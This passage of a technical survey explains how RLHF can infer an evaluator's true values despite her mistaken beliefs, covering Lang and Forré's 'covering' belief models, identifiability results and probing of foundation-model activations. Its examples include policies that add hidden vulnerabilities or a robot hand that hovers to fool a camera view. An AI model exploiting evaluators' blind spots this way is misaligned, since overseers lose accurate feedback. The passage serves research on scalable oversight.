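### Earlier attempts to infer values and mistakes together

The idea that a person's choices depend on her beliefs as well as her values is much older than RLHF. Ten years before the belief-model paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presented an algorithm that infers both from what a person does.

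The test case was a simulated person walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The algorithm started with many possible descriptions of this person, which differed in how much the person liked each restaurant, what they believed about opening hours, how strongly they preferred immediate pleasure, and how randomly they acted. It then calculated how probable each description was, given the path the person took.

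In one case, the person takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a closed noodle shop. He may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route because he knows he would give in to temptation, or he may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. His path is evidence that he likes noodles a lot only if he strongly believed the shop was open. If we don't know what he believed, his preference for noodles is undetermined, like the weight on vulnerabilities.

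Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's explanations with those of human judges. In two scenarios, with 31 and 40 participants, the algorithm and the participants ranked the same one of four kinds of explanation as least plausible. In another test, a person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, because he seemed to have gone out of his way to avoid temptation. Of 50 participants, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the human majority may be due to chance. A version of the algorithm that did not model temptation inferred that he preferred doughnuts.

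Evans and colleagues infer beliefs and preferences together, starting from a prior probability for each possible person. Lang and Forré take the beliefs as given and solve for the weights. This makes it easier to prove what the feedback determines, but someone still has to find out what the evaluator believes.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, came at the problem from another side. They wanted one formula for everything a person does that carries information about her values. The formula treats each piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options, and uses a *grounding function* ψ to translate every option into a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. In the notation used here,

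P(c) ∝ exp(β · average of G(ξ) over ψ(c))

where a larger β means fewer random errors. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The method is most useful for behaviour that does not look like feedback. For example, someone who switches off a robot has chosen that over doing nothing. The grounding function translates switching it off into the robot's movements so far, followed by standing still, and translates doing nothing into what the robot was about to do. The robot can then infer that the person prefers the trajectory in which it stops.

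For ordinary comparisons, Jeon and colleagues let ψ return each trajectory unchanged, which assumes that the evaluator knows what happened. If ψ instead returns her belief B(ξ | o) about which trajectory produced an observation, the formula gives the choices of the mistaken evaluators in the 2024 paper. Belief models go further and ground an observation in a list of feature strengths that need not match any real trajectory.

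Other researchers have modelled mistakes about how the world works. Dandekar and colleagues describe two such methods. Reddy and colleagues (2018) explain a person's poor demonstrations by her misunderstanding of the environment, and Gong and Zhang (2020) infer such misunderstandings together with the reward function. For example, a driver who brakes too late on ice may value safety as much as anyone but overestimate the grip of the tyres. A belief model for RLHF instead deals with the evaluator's mistakes about what has already happened.

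*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* stays closer to standard practice. It proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula to represent what annotators know and how well they judge, so developers can keep their existing training methods. Modelling a label's reliability requires less information than modelling what the evaluator believed, but it may also recover less. For example, a method that only gave less weight to the rating of o₅ would lose some good evidence about the value of valid code.

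### The objection that behaviour cannot separate values from errors

All of these methods explain a person's behaviour as a combination of what she wants and what she gets wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

They describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R captures what she wants, and the *planner* p turns any reward function into a policy. All her rationality, ignorance and bias are part of p. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

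Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any R and any policy π, there is a planner for which p(R) = π, namely one that produces π whatever the person wants. They acknowledge that the theorem is trivial. It holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observations do not help identify R.

The usual reply to such results is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that this favours absurd explanations. Three of them are about as short as any explanation can be:

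- The person wants nothing and follows her policy anyway.
- She wants to do precisely what she does at every moment, and succeeds perfectly.
- She wants to avoid precisely what she does at every moment, and fails perfectly.

Choosing the simplest explanation of the evaluator's behaviour cannot even establish whether she wants an outcome or wants to avoid it. Any sensible account of her values and biases can be changed by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse it back before acting. The changed account predicts the same behaviour and is barely longer as a program, but it assigns her the opposite values.

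They also argue that a sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it must record how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, people bid more for goods after writing down a high number, and the effect is stronger for some goods than for others. This part of the argument is a conjecture with qualitative support. The rest of the argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account happens to be the shortest program. Most people would find that objection too convenient to be convincing.

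The same objection applies to evaluators' ratings. Suppose a second reviewer likes vulnerabilities, giving them a weight of +5, but otherwise has the same weights as the first. She never notices a vulnerability, and she mistakes the one in o₁ for a serious syntax error with a strength of 2.5. She therefore rates o₁ at −5 + 2 = −3 and o₅ at 2. All five of her ratings match the first reviewer's, but a policy trained on her values would add vulnerabilities on purpose.

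This is not a quirk of the example. Take any nonzero weights R′ and choose an invertible matrix A with R′ = A⁻¹R. An evaluator with weights R′ and beliefs Aᵀε(o) gives every observation the same score as before, because

⟨Aᵀε(o), A⁻¹R⟩ = ⟨ε(o), R⟩

If nothing is known about ε, even perfect feedback is compatible with any set of nonzero weights.

### What a belief model assumes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, not that the task is hopeless. These are assumptions about the person's values or her planner that nobody can deduce from her behaviour alone. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational.

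A belief model is an assumption of this kind. It rules out the second reviewer by specifying what the evaluator believed about each block. Once ε is fixed, a complete model leaves only one return function. The completeness proof is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the two start from different information.

Whether this is a good answer depends on where ε comes from. There are more ways to find out about a reviewer's beliefs than about her values. A developer can ask her which faults she saw, plant a known vulnerability, or record which files she opened. If the first reviewer reports a vulnerability in o₁ and none in o₅, that is strong evidence against the syntax error explanation. Her answers are themselves behaviour, so relying on them means assuming that they are sincere. People routinely make that assumption in conversation, and it is far weaker than assuming that she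 sees everything.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that a modest assumption can be enough to infer a person's preferences. It studies yes-or-no decisions made without all the facts, such as whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. These decisions depend on how the person weighs one type of mistake against the other. The paper finds that this trade-off is easier to learn when the facts are more uncertain, and that an observer can identify it exactly even if the person's decisions are not optimal. The result covers one narrow class of decisions under stated conditions, so it does not conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

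The equation G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩ also makes the strong assumption that the evaluator correctly weighs the features she believes are present, even if she is wrong about the facts. If she rates a block harshly because the previous one was excellent, or likes long comments more than she would on reflection, the model can only attribute the error to her values. False beliefs are probably the main problem when a reviewer misses security holes, but they may not be when someone judges a political essay.

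Beliefs can also change while the evaluator works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on inferring rewards from uncertain or imperfect people assumes that these people follow a fixed policy. A reviewer who learns to recognise a type of vulnerability halfway through a project would rate o₅ at 2 in the first week and at −3 in the last. A developer who applies one function ε to both ratings will misread at least one of them, so she has to re-estimate the reviewer's beliefs as they change.

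The hardest requirement to meet is λ, because the second step of the method needs the true strength of every feature in every training trajectory, including features the evaluator could not detect. A developer who could compute whether a program contains a vulnerability could tell the reviewer, who would then rate the program correctly. An exact belief model is therefore hardest to build where people most need one, and the proposal is useful in practice only if a less exact model is good enough.

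## Belief models that cover the true one

To build an exact belief model, a developer would have to list the features an evaluator cares about, and nobody can do that. A code reviewer may explain that she dislikes a program because it is insecure and hard to follow, but she also reacts to things she can't put into words. Even her idea of a vulnerability may not match any textbook definition. Lang and Forré therefore let the developer choose any features, as long as the resulting belief model can imitate the evaluator's. They call this relation *covering*.

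### What covering requires

Let λ, ε and V describe the evaluator's true belief model, which the developer does not know. Let λ̂, ε̂ and V̂ describe the developer's model. The two feature lists can differ in content and in length.

The developer's model covers the true one if, for every weight vector R in V, there is a weight vector R̂ in V̂ such that

⟨λ̂(ξ), R̂⟩ = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ for every trajectory ξ

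⟨ε̂(o), R̂⟩ = ⟨ε(o), R⟩ for every observation o

The first equation ensures that the developer's model gives the right return for every trajectory, and the second ensures that it gives every observation the same rating the evaluator would. The definition includes every R in V because the developer does not know in advance which one is the evaluator's.

The same R̂ has to satisfy both equations. Suppose vulnerability is the only feature, with a true weight of −5, and the reviewer is half sure that a vulnerability is present. If the developer models her as certain, R̂ needs a weight of −5 to produce the right returns but −2.5 to produce her ratings, so the developer's belief model does not cover the true one.

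### Why covering is enough

The main theorem about covering has two parts, both with short proofs. The linear map Λ̂ takes the developer's weights to returns, and the linear map Ê takes them to ratings, as Λ and E do for the true model. We assume that V and V̂ are linear spaces.

The first part is that a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one:

1. Take any change in returns that the evaluator's ratings cannot reveal. It has the form Λ(N), where N is in V and E(N) = 0.
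2. Because the developer's model covers the true one, there is an N̂ in V̂ with Λ̂(N̂) = Λ(N) and Ê(N̂) = E(N) = 0.
3. The same change in returns is therefore undetectable in the developer's model too.

A covering model can thus be too uncertain about the return function, but it never rules out a possibility that the true model leaves open. If the covering model has no ambiguity, the true model has none either.

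The second part matters more in practice. If a covering model is complete, any admissible weights that fit the feedback give the true return function:

1. Let G and G_O be the true return function and the evaluator's true ratings. Suppose the developer finds some R̂ in V̂ that fits the ratings, so Ê(R̂) = G_O.
2. By covering, there is also an R̂* in V̂ with Ê(R̂*) = G_O and Λ̂(R̂*) = G. The developer does not need to know R̂*.
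3. The difference R̂ − R̂* changes no rating. Since the model is complete, it changes no return either.
4. So Λ̂(R̂) = Λ̂(R̂*) = G.

The developer learns how good each trajectory is without learning the evaluator's own features or weights. If the covering model isn't complete, the true return function is still among those that fit the feedback, but the developer can't tell which one it is.

Lang and Forré also give a version for comparisons, which determine the ratings only up to a constant. The argument is nearly the same. A weight change that shifts every rating by the same amount must also shift every return by a single amount, and the developer then recovers the return function up to a constant.

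A developer can check completeness before collecting any ratings, because it depends only on λ̂, ε̂ and V̂. Whether the belief model covers the true one depends on the evaluator, whose features nobody can list. If no admissible weights fit noiseless ratings, the model does not cover the true one, but a perfect fit does not prove coverage.

### Two kinds of vulnerability

This example, which is not from the paper, shows how a covering model can have more ambiguity than the true one. The reviewer has a single feature, the number of vulnerabilities in a program, with a weight of −5. The developer's model separates vulnerabilities into memory errors and leaked passwords. The trained system produces both, but the reviewer only sees programs with memory errors, which she always notices.

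| Program | Reviewer's feature | Developer's features | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| One memory error | 1 | (1, 0) | −5 |
| One leaked password | 1 | (0, 1) | −5 |

The developer's model covers the reviewer's. Whatever weight R she has, the weights (R, R) reproduce both her returns and her ratings.

The reviewer's own model is complete because one rating of a program with a memory error determines its only weight. In the developer's model, that rating fixes the first weight at −5 but leaves the second undetermined. The weights (−5, 0) and (−5, 20) fit every rating just as well as the correct weights, (−5, −5). A fitting method that prefers small weights would choose (−5, 0), and a policy trained on those weights would not be penalized for leaking passwords.

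The developer can remove the ambiguity by allowing only equal weights, so that V̂ contains just the vectors (r, r). The restricted model still covers the reviewer's and is now complete. The rating of −5 for a memory error gives r = −5, which is also the correct weight for leaked passwords.

But the restriction is safe only if the reviewer minds both kinds equally. A reviewer who minds leaked passwords twice as much would give the same ratings, since she never sees one. The restricted model would then estimate the return of a program with a leaked password as −5 instead of −10, while fitting the data perfectly. Showing her one leaked password, and making sure she notices it, would reveal how much she minds it without any assumption about her values.

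### Translating between feature lists

Lang and Forré also describe covering in terms of a translation between the two feature lists. Suppose there is a matrix T that computes the evaluator's features from the developer's:

λ(ξ) = Tλ̂(ξ) and ε(o) = Tε̂(o)

In the vulnerability example, T is the row (1, 1), which adds memory errors and leaked passwords to get the number of vulnerabilities.

Such a translation gives the weights that covering needs. Since

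⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ = ⟨Tλ̂(ξ), R⟩ = ⟨λ̂(ξ), TᵀR⟩

and the same holds for ε, the developer's model can use R̂ = TᵀR. These weights also have to be admissible. If V̂ excluded (−5, −5), the translation would still exist, but the model could not reproduce the reviewer's returns.

The converse holds when V contains every weight vector. If an evaluator cares only about her first feature and gives it a weight of 1, her returns are the true strengths of that feature and her ratings are the strengths she believes it has. Because the model covers the true one, some R̂ reproduces both, and this R̂ is the first row of T. Repeating this for each feature gives the whole matrix. When V is smaller, covering is equivalent to the existence of a linear map from V to V̂ that preserves returns and ratings, but this map need not correspond to a translation of every feature.

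The translation has to be linear, which limits the features a developer can leave out. Suppose a reviewer objects to vulnerabilities only in programs that handle payments, and the developer's model has one feature for "vulnerable" and one for "handles payments". A vulnerable program that handles no payments has a return of 0, and so does a safe program that handles them. Both weights must then be 0, so the model also assigns 0 to a vulnerable program that handles payments, even though the reviewer strongly objects to it. The developer has to add a separate feature for the combination.

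Adding the combination also means finding out how strongly the reviewer believes in it. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that a program is vulnerable and a 50% chance that it handles payments, she could put the chance of both anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how she thinks the two are related.

Since the translation must also turn ε̂ into ε, the developer still has to know what the evaluator believed, but errors about this matter only if they change the evaluator's own features after translation. Suppose the reviewer mistakes a leaked password for a memory error, and the developer thinks she recognised it correctly. The developer then has the wrong ε̂, but this does no harm when (1, 1) is the right translation, because the reviewer counts one vulnerability either way.

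### A hand and a button

Lang and Forré illustrate covering with a hand and a button on a 2×2 grid, which the evaluator sees only from below. They compare three belief models and find that assuming symmetry removes the ambiguity in two of them but not the third. The version here uses different features and numbers to show how that can happen.

The grid is vertical, with two columns and two rows. A robot moves the hand, and only the final positions count. The evaluator wants the hand on the button and takes off 2 points for each step between them, so the return is 0 if they are in the same cell, −2 if they are in neighbouring cells and −4 if they are diagonally opposite.

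From below, she sees the columns but not the heights, and she assumes the hand and the button are at the same height. She therefore gives a rating of 0 whenever they are in the same column and −2 otherwise. Ordinary RLHF would count a hand hovering directly above the button as a success, much like the robot hand in OpenAI's 2017 experiment.

Consider three models that a developer might use:

- *Gaps* has two features, the horizontal and the vertical distance between the hand and the button.
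- *Directions* has four features, which record whether the button is to the left of the hand, to its right, above it or below it.
- *Arrangements* has 16 features, one for each combination of hand and button positions. When the evaluator sees only the columns, this model gives a 50% chance to both being low and 50% to both being high.

All three models cover the evaluator's model. The smaller models reproduce her returns and ratings when every gap or every direction has a weight of −2. The largest model reproduces them when each arrangement's weight equals its return.

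None of them is complete, because the evaluator never believes there is a vertical gap. The developer could also assume that rotating or mirroring the whole grid does not change how good an arrangement is. The table counts the independent ways the returns could change without changing any rating.

| Model | Without symmetry | With symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | 1 | 0 |
| Directions | 2 | 0 |
| Arrangements | 12 | 1 |

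Rotating the grid by a quarter turn changes a horizontal gap into a vertical one, so under symmetry both gaps must have the same weight. Rotations also map each direction to every other, so all four directions share one weight. The evaluator reveals that weight when she rates a hand in the wrong column. Both models then give the correct return for all 16 arrangements, including −2 for the hovering hand.

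For the largest model, symmetry divides the arrangements of the hand and the button into three groups: same cell, neighbouring cells and diagonally opposite cells. No rotation or reflection turns an arrangement in one group into one in another, so each group has its own weight. The ratings determine the weights for the same cell and for neighbouring cells. They don't determine the third weight, because the evaluator never believes that the hand and the button are diagonally opposite.

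Symmetry still helps a great deal here, because the hovering hand now correctly scores −2. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if the fitted weight for diagonal arrangements is negative, because the best policy still moves the hand onto the button. If the weight is positive, the policy moves the hand to the opposite corner.

Moving the camera to the side would sometimes give the two smaller models the missing information without a symmetry assumption. It would not help the largest model with diagonals if the evaluator, seeing only heights, assumed that the hand and the button were in the same column. She would need a front view, which shows both columns and heights.

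### The price of a broader model

The largest model has more ambiguity because it allows for more kinds of evaluator. Another evaluator might give −10 to a diagonal arrangement and otherwise agree with the one above. Her ratings from below would be exactly the same. The gap and direction models, with symmetry, would fit those ratings perfectly but infer −4 for a diagonal arrangement. The largest model covers her too, and it would correctly leave the value undetermined.

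Lang and Forré describe a trade-off in which a broader belief model is more likely to cover the true one but tends to leave more ambiguity. If a developer adds features to a model or allows more weights, the new model covers the old one, since it can give any new features a weight of zero. By the first part of the theorem, the new model therefore has at least as much ambiguity as the old one.

In the extreme case, a model has a separate feature for every trajectory and another for every observation. Returns depend only on the weights of the trajectory features, and ratings depend only on the weights of the observation features. Because the developer can set the two groups of weights independently, the model covers every possible evaluator, but even perfect feedback reveals nothing about the returns. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem, there is no assumption about how ratings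 relate to values.

Developers can reduce ambiguity either by narrowing the belief model or by showing the evaluator more. Narrowing takes no extra labour, but the model may then fail to cover the true one, and the fit won't reveal this. Showing the evaluator more takes oversight effort but keeps the coverage. When ratings are noisy, even a complete broad model needs more labels than a narrower one, because the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

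It therefore makes sense to start with a model that is probably too broad and find out which weights the feedback doesn't determine. The developer can then have evaluators focus on those weights, and assume something like symmetry only where the missing observation can't be obtained. This is easier for a grid than for a network with thousands of features, such as the foundation models that Lang and Forré propose to use.

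### A covering model that presupposes the answer

A belief model can cover the true one without being useful. For example, a model could have one feature, "how good the trajectory is", whose true strength is G(ξ) and whose believed strength is G_O(o). With a weight of 1, this model reproduces the evaluator's returns and ratings exactly. It is also complete as long as she gives at least one nonzero rating.

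Lang and Forré discuss this trivial model to show that the proposal also needs a belief model that is easier to obtain than the return function G. To compute the feature's true strength, the developer would already have to know G, so there would be nothing left to learn.

The definition of covering doesn't measure how easy a model is to obtain, so this is a matter of judgment. "Contains a memory error" is a good feature in this respect because security experts can check for one without knowing how much a particular reviewer minds it. "Is well written" is closer to the trivial model, because whoever measures it must decide what good writing is, and the reviewer may disagree.

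The same goes for beliefs. A reviewer can report which faults she noticed without saying how bad they were, but it would be much harder to separate how well written she believes a text is from the rating she gives it.

### When a model is only nearly right

In the theory, covering is all or nothing. For example, a reviewer may dislike slow programs very slightly, with a weight of −0.01. If the developer's features cannot express slowness, the developer's model does not cover the reviewer's and the theorem no longer applies, although the harm is probably tiny. Real models will nearly always have gaps like this. Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximate covering to future work.

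Their proof suggests what such a theory might look like. Suppose some admissible weights R̂* reproduce every true return to within *a* points and every rating to within *b* points. Let κ be the largest change in any return that an admissible weight change can cause while changing each rating by at most 1 point. If there are finitely many trajectories and observations and the developer's model is complete, κ is finite.

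Now let the developer choose the weights R̂ whose largest rating error is as small as possible. That error is at most *b*, since R̂* achieves *b*. The ratings from R̂ and R̂* therefore differ by at most 2*b*, and their returns by at most 2κ*b*. Adding the error of R̂* itself gives

largest error in any return ≤ a + 2κb

In the gap model with symmetry, changing the shared weight by 1 moves the ratings by at most 1 and the return of a diagonal arrangement by 2, so κ is 2. If *a* and *b* are both 0.1, no return is off by more than 0.1 + 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 points. A policy that is best by the learned returns then loses at most twice that, or 1 point, in true expected return. The guarantee is this strong because it limits the error on every trajectory, including those evaluators never saw.

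The size of κ depends mostly on how strongly the evaluator believes that the features that matter are present. Suppose a reviewer's true weight on vulnerabilities is −5. If she is 90% sure that a program contains one and the developer assumes she is certain, the inferred weight is −4.5. If she is only 10% sure and the developer assumes 20%, the inferred weight is −2.5. The developer misjudges her belief by 10 percentage points in both cases, but the error in the inferred weight is five times as large in the second.

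For their 2024 theory of beliefs about whole trajectories, Lang and colleagues had already proved that when those beliefs leave no ambiguity, small errors in the table of belief probabilities cause only small errors in the return function. The result does not extend directly to a developer whose feature list differs from the evaluator's, and it gives no guarantee where ambiguity remains.

For reward learning in general, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that one can construct small biases in a person's behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. They checked these conclusions in control tasks with both simulated and human data.

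A small bias in a reviewer's ratings can cause a large error in the inferred weight, and the error grows as the programs she compares seem more alike to her. Suppose two programs seem identical to her, except that she thinks a vulnerability is 1 percentage point more likely in one of them. With a weight of −5, she should rate that program 0.05 points lower. If she rates it 0.1 points too high, the developer infers a weight of +5. The bias has to fall on the right program to have this effect, which is why Hong and colleagues call such biases adversarial. An evaluator's mistakes are not usually chosen to mislead the developer, although training may favour trajectories on which the reward model errs.

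*Human irrationality* (2021) found that large errors in the human model harmed reward inference far more than the person's irrationality itself did. It used randomly generated decision problems and a simulated car to compare inference using the correct model of a person's irrationality with inference that always assumed a standard, nearly rational person. The irrationality sometimes even made the reward easier to infer.

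In one of the paper's examples, a person looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because a reward at the top is too far away for her to see. An observer who assumes that she considered both concludes that the bottom reward cannot be much smaller than the top one. But her choice is no evidence about the top reward, because she did not know it was there. The developer who assumes that a reviewer saw every vulnerability makes the same kind of error. These 2021 experiments use small problems and compare a correct model with a crude default, so they do not show how well a nearly correct model would do.

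Dandekar and colleagues have since bounded the error of the final policy, which is closer to what a developer cares about than the error of the reward. Their bound concerns how far the evaluator's beliefs about what the agent can do are from an ideal set of beliefs. A developer could model even ideal beliefs badly, so this bound does not replace a theory of approximate covering.

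## Building a covering model from a foundation model

Nobody can list every feature a code reviewer cares about, but a large language model may already compute most of them. A model that predicts text well has to represent many properties people write about, such as whether a program is safe or an argument is clear. Lang and Forré therefore propose taking the features from the internal activations of a foundation model, a large pretrained network like the ones behind chatbots. The developer does not have to name the features or know where in the network they are.

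### From activations to a trained policy

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token, which is a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers called activations. In Llama-3 8B, the list has 4,096 entries. The procedure uses these lists as feature vectors:

1. Give a capable model the full trajectory, including whatever the evaluator did not see, and record its activations. These are λ̂(ξ).
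2. Adapt the model so that it understands the behaviour no better than the evaluator does. Give it the evaluator's observation and record the activations at the same place in the network. These are ε̂(o).
3. Fit a linear probe, which is a single weight vector R̂, so that ⟨ε̂(o), R̂⟩ matches the evaluator's ratings.
4. Apply the same weights to the activations of the original model and score each trajectory by ⟨λ̂(ξ), R̂⟩.
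5. Train the policy on those scores with ordinary reinforcement learning.

If this works for program o₅ from the code-review example, the adapted model's activations don't represent the vulnerability the reviewer missed, while the original model's activations do. The probe then fits her rating of 2 but gives the program a return of −3.

An ordinary reward model also computes a weighted sum of a language model's activations, but it uses the same activations for fitting and for scoring. Its training usually changes the whole network as well as the final weights, whereas here only the probe is trained on the feedback.

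Covering requires a single matrix T that turns λ̂ into the evaluator's true features and ε̂ into her believed ones, so each concept has to lie in the same direction in both sets of activations. The original model also has to represent the trajectory accurately. If neither the model nor the evaluator can recognise a certain kind of backdoor, λ̂ has no feature for it, and the policy is not penalised for adding such a backdoor.

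### Making a model that knows less

Lang and Forré suggest three ways to obtain ε̂. The simplest is to show the unchanged model only what the evaluator saw, such as the log file instead of the full record of the installation. Both sets of activations then come from one network, which is good reason to expect concepts to lie in the same directions in both.

This procedure handles hidden information but not the evaluator's limited time or skill. A strong model that reads the same program as the reviewer may well spot the vulnerability she missed. If the evaluator sees everything, ε̂ equals λ̂, and the procedure treats every mistake as a preference, just as ordinary RLHF does. Even when something is hidden, the model may guess differently from the evaluator. In the CUDA example, a trusting evaluator might think there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure. If the model's activations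 correspond to a 50% chance, the probe will misread her ratings.

The second option is to prompt the model to think like the evaluator. A prompt can describe limits on skill and time, for example that the evaluator is a student with ten minutes to check the program. The model may describe the student's mistakes correctly while its activations still contain the truth. This is harmless if the truth has its own direction, because the ratings do not depend on that direction and the probe can learn to ignore it. If one direction mixes the truth with the student's beliefs, the inferred weight will be wrong.

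The third option is an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, which cannot leak what the model learned later. However, later training may change which directions represent which concepts. Suppose the finished model's first two features are vulnerability and validity, and the checkpoint has them in the opposite order. A probe fitted to the checkpoint would learn the weights (2, −5), which would reward vulnerabilities and penalize valid code when applied to the finished model. A developer could try to correct this by fitting a linear map between the two networks on easy examples that both handle well.

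A checkpoint may also make different mistakes from a person, even if it makes them equally often. Suppose the reviewer and the checkpoint each miss half of all vulnerabilities, independently of each other. When the checkpoint detects a vulnerability, the reviewer noticed it only half the time, so her average rating falls by 2.5 points instead of 5. If most programs have no vulnerabilities, the probe's weight will be about −2.5, which is no better than assuming that she saw everything.

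Training on human data might bring a model's mistakes closer to people's. Lang and Forré mention Centaur, which Binz and colleagues (preprint 2024; *Nature* 2025) made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models did, and its activations became more similar to human brain activity. This is some evidence that fine-tuning can make a model more human-like, but good predictions of choices do not show that the activations contain people's beliefs in a form the probe could use. Most psychology experiments are also very different from reviewing code.

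### Can a weighted sum pick out the right concepts?

Some support for linear features came from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number stands for one recognisable concept. If this worked well, it would show the developer that concepts lie along separate directions, and which direction represents which concept.

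Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether these lists help on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They compared probes trained on Gemma-2-9B's activations with probes trained on the autoencoder's features, and for each task chose the method that did best on validation data. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an autoencoder probe on only 14 tasks, and adding autoencoder probes to the available methods slightly lowered average performance on the test data.

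Autoencoders gave no meaningful improvement with fewer labels (as few as two), with unbalanced classes, or when up to half of the labels were wrong, although the team had expected them to be more useful under such difficult conditions. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language, ordinary logistic regression on the activations did better than the autoencoders.

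Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result when they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. Linear probes needed little compute and worked very well, and the team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders.

These results are stronger evidence against autoencoders than against belief models. Logistic regression on activations is a linear probe, so its success suggests that a weighted sum of activations can pick out many concepts. Covering requires only that the matrix T exists, so the developer does not have to find the individual features. A reliable list of features would still have helped the developer discard irrelevant ones and so reduce the number of weights.

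The evidence from these tasks is also weaker than covering requires. Kantamneni and colleagues measured how often a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one. A probe can rank them perfectly and still get the strengths wrong. For example, if a reviewer is 30% sure that a program is vulnerable, the weighted sum has to equal 0.3, not just fall between the values for "safe" and "vulnerable". Features that depend on combinations, such as a vulnerability in a program that handles payments, also need their own directions.

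### How models represent mistaken beliefs

Prompting a model to think like the evaluator can only work if the model represents a false belief separately from the facts. Researchers test this with stories such as one in which Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. A reader who follows the story knows that the chocolate is in the green cupboard and that Maxi thinks it is in the blue one.

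The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B in which linear probes could read both the character's belief and the reader's. When the researchers pushed the activations along the probe directions, the models' performance changed, even on tasks not used to train the probes. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions had more reliable representations of beliefs. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found linearly readable beliefs in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that processes video. This setting is closer to that of evaluators who watch recordings of a robot.

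In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how Llama-3-70B answers such questions. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers copied activations from one story into another and watched how the answer changed. Copying the final token's activations in the late layers made the model name the drink from the other story, while copying them in the middle layers made it name the wrong drink from the original story. The model apparently first finds where the answer is in the text and then fetches the word. Both effects occurred in all 80 stories, which the researchers had selected because the model already answered them correctly.

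If models retrieve beliefs only when a question calls for them, the activations at the end of a program may not contain the reviewer's beliefs about it. The prompt then has to ask what she believes before the developer records ε̂. A question about vulnerabilities might bring up only her belief about vulnerabilities, but the probe needs a single vector that contains everything affecting her rating. Each question in these experiments was about a single belief, so the results do not show whether a general question such as "What does she think of this program?" would be enough.

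*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on whether one probe can work for both beliefs and facts. The study used short texts like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In three models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, the researchers found a small set of directions in the activations that controls which colour the model names. Directions trained to control answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of their usual effect. A different part of the activations, at the end of the question, determines whether the model answers with the believed or the real colour.

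This is encouraging for step 4, which applies weights learned from beliefs to facts. If other features work like the colour of a cup, the same directions encode the believed value in ε̂ and the true value in λ̂. But the two sets of activations can still differ in other directions. In one model, a probe could perfectly distinguish colour words in statements of belief from those in statements of fact. Any weight learned for such a direction from the evaluator's ratings might not carry over to λ̂.

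In the same study, when a question mentioned neither belief nor reality, the models gave the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases. A developer whose prompt does not clearly ask for the evaluator's view could therefore end up with an ε̂ nearly the same as λ̂.

Models of this size can track what a character sees. In another test, Anna and Ben painted a cup different colours, and an observer saw only one of them do it. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter the observer saw, the model's answer about the observer's belief changed in about 99% of cases. Three models with about 3 billion parameters could not do the basic task reliably.

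All the characters in these stories are wrong because they missed an event. None of these experiments tests whether a model can represent the mistake of a reviewer who reads the faulty line but does not understand it. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) found that, in a simulation of everyday situations, GPT-4o-mini failed to use people's beliefs to interpret what they said, even though the prompt stated those beliefs. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, and the survey reports that frontier models match people on many tests of this ability. However, they do not always act on the beliefs they correctly attribute to others.

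### Comparisons leave more undetermined

With exact ratings, a covering model is complete if the believed feature vectors span the true ones. When evaluators only make comparisons, this condition is no longer sufficient, because a change in weights also goes unnoticed if it shifts every rating by the same amount t. Suppose that

λ̂(ξ) = c₁ε̂(o₁) + c₂ε̂(o₂) + …

Such a change shifts the return of ξ by t(c₁ + c₂ + …). If the sum of the coefficients differs between trajectories, their returns shift by different amounts, and the learned ranking may be wrong.

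For example, the wrong weights that fitted Alice's comparisons raised the ratings of all four stories by 1 point. The features of a new story that contains only a moral lesson equal three times those of story 2, minus those of story 4. The wrong weights therefore raise its rating by 3 − 1 = 2 points instead of 1.

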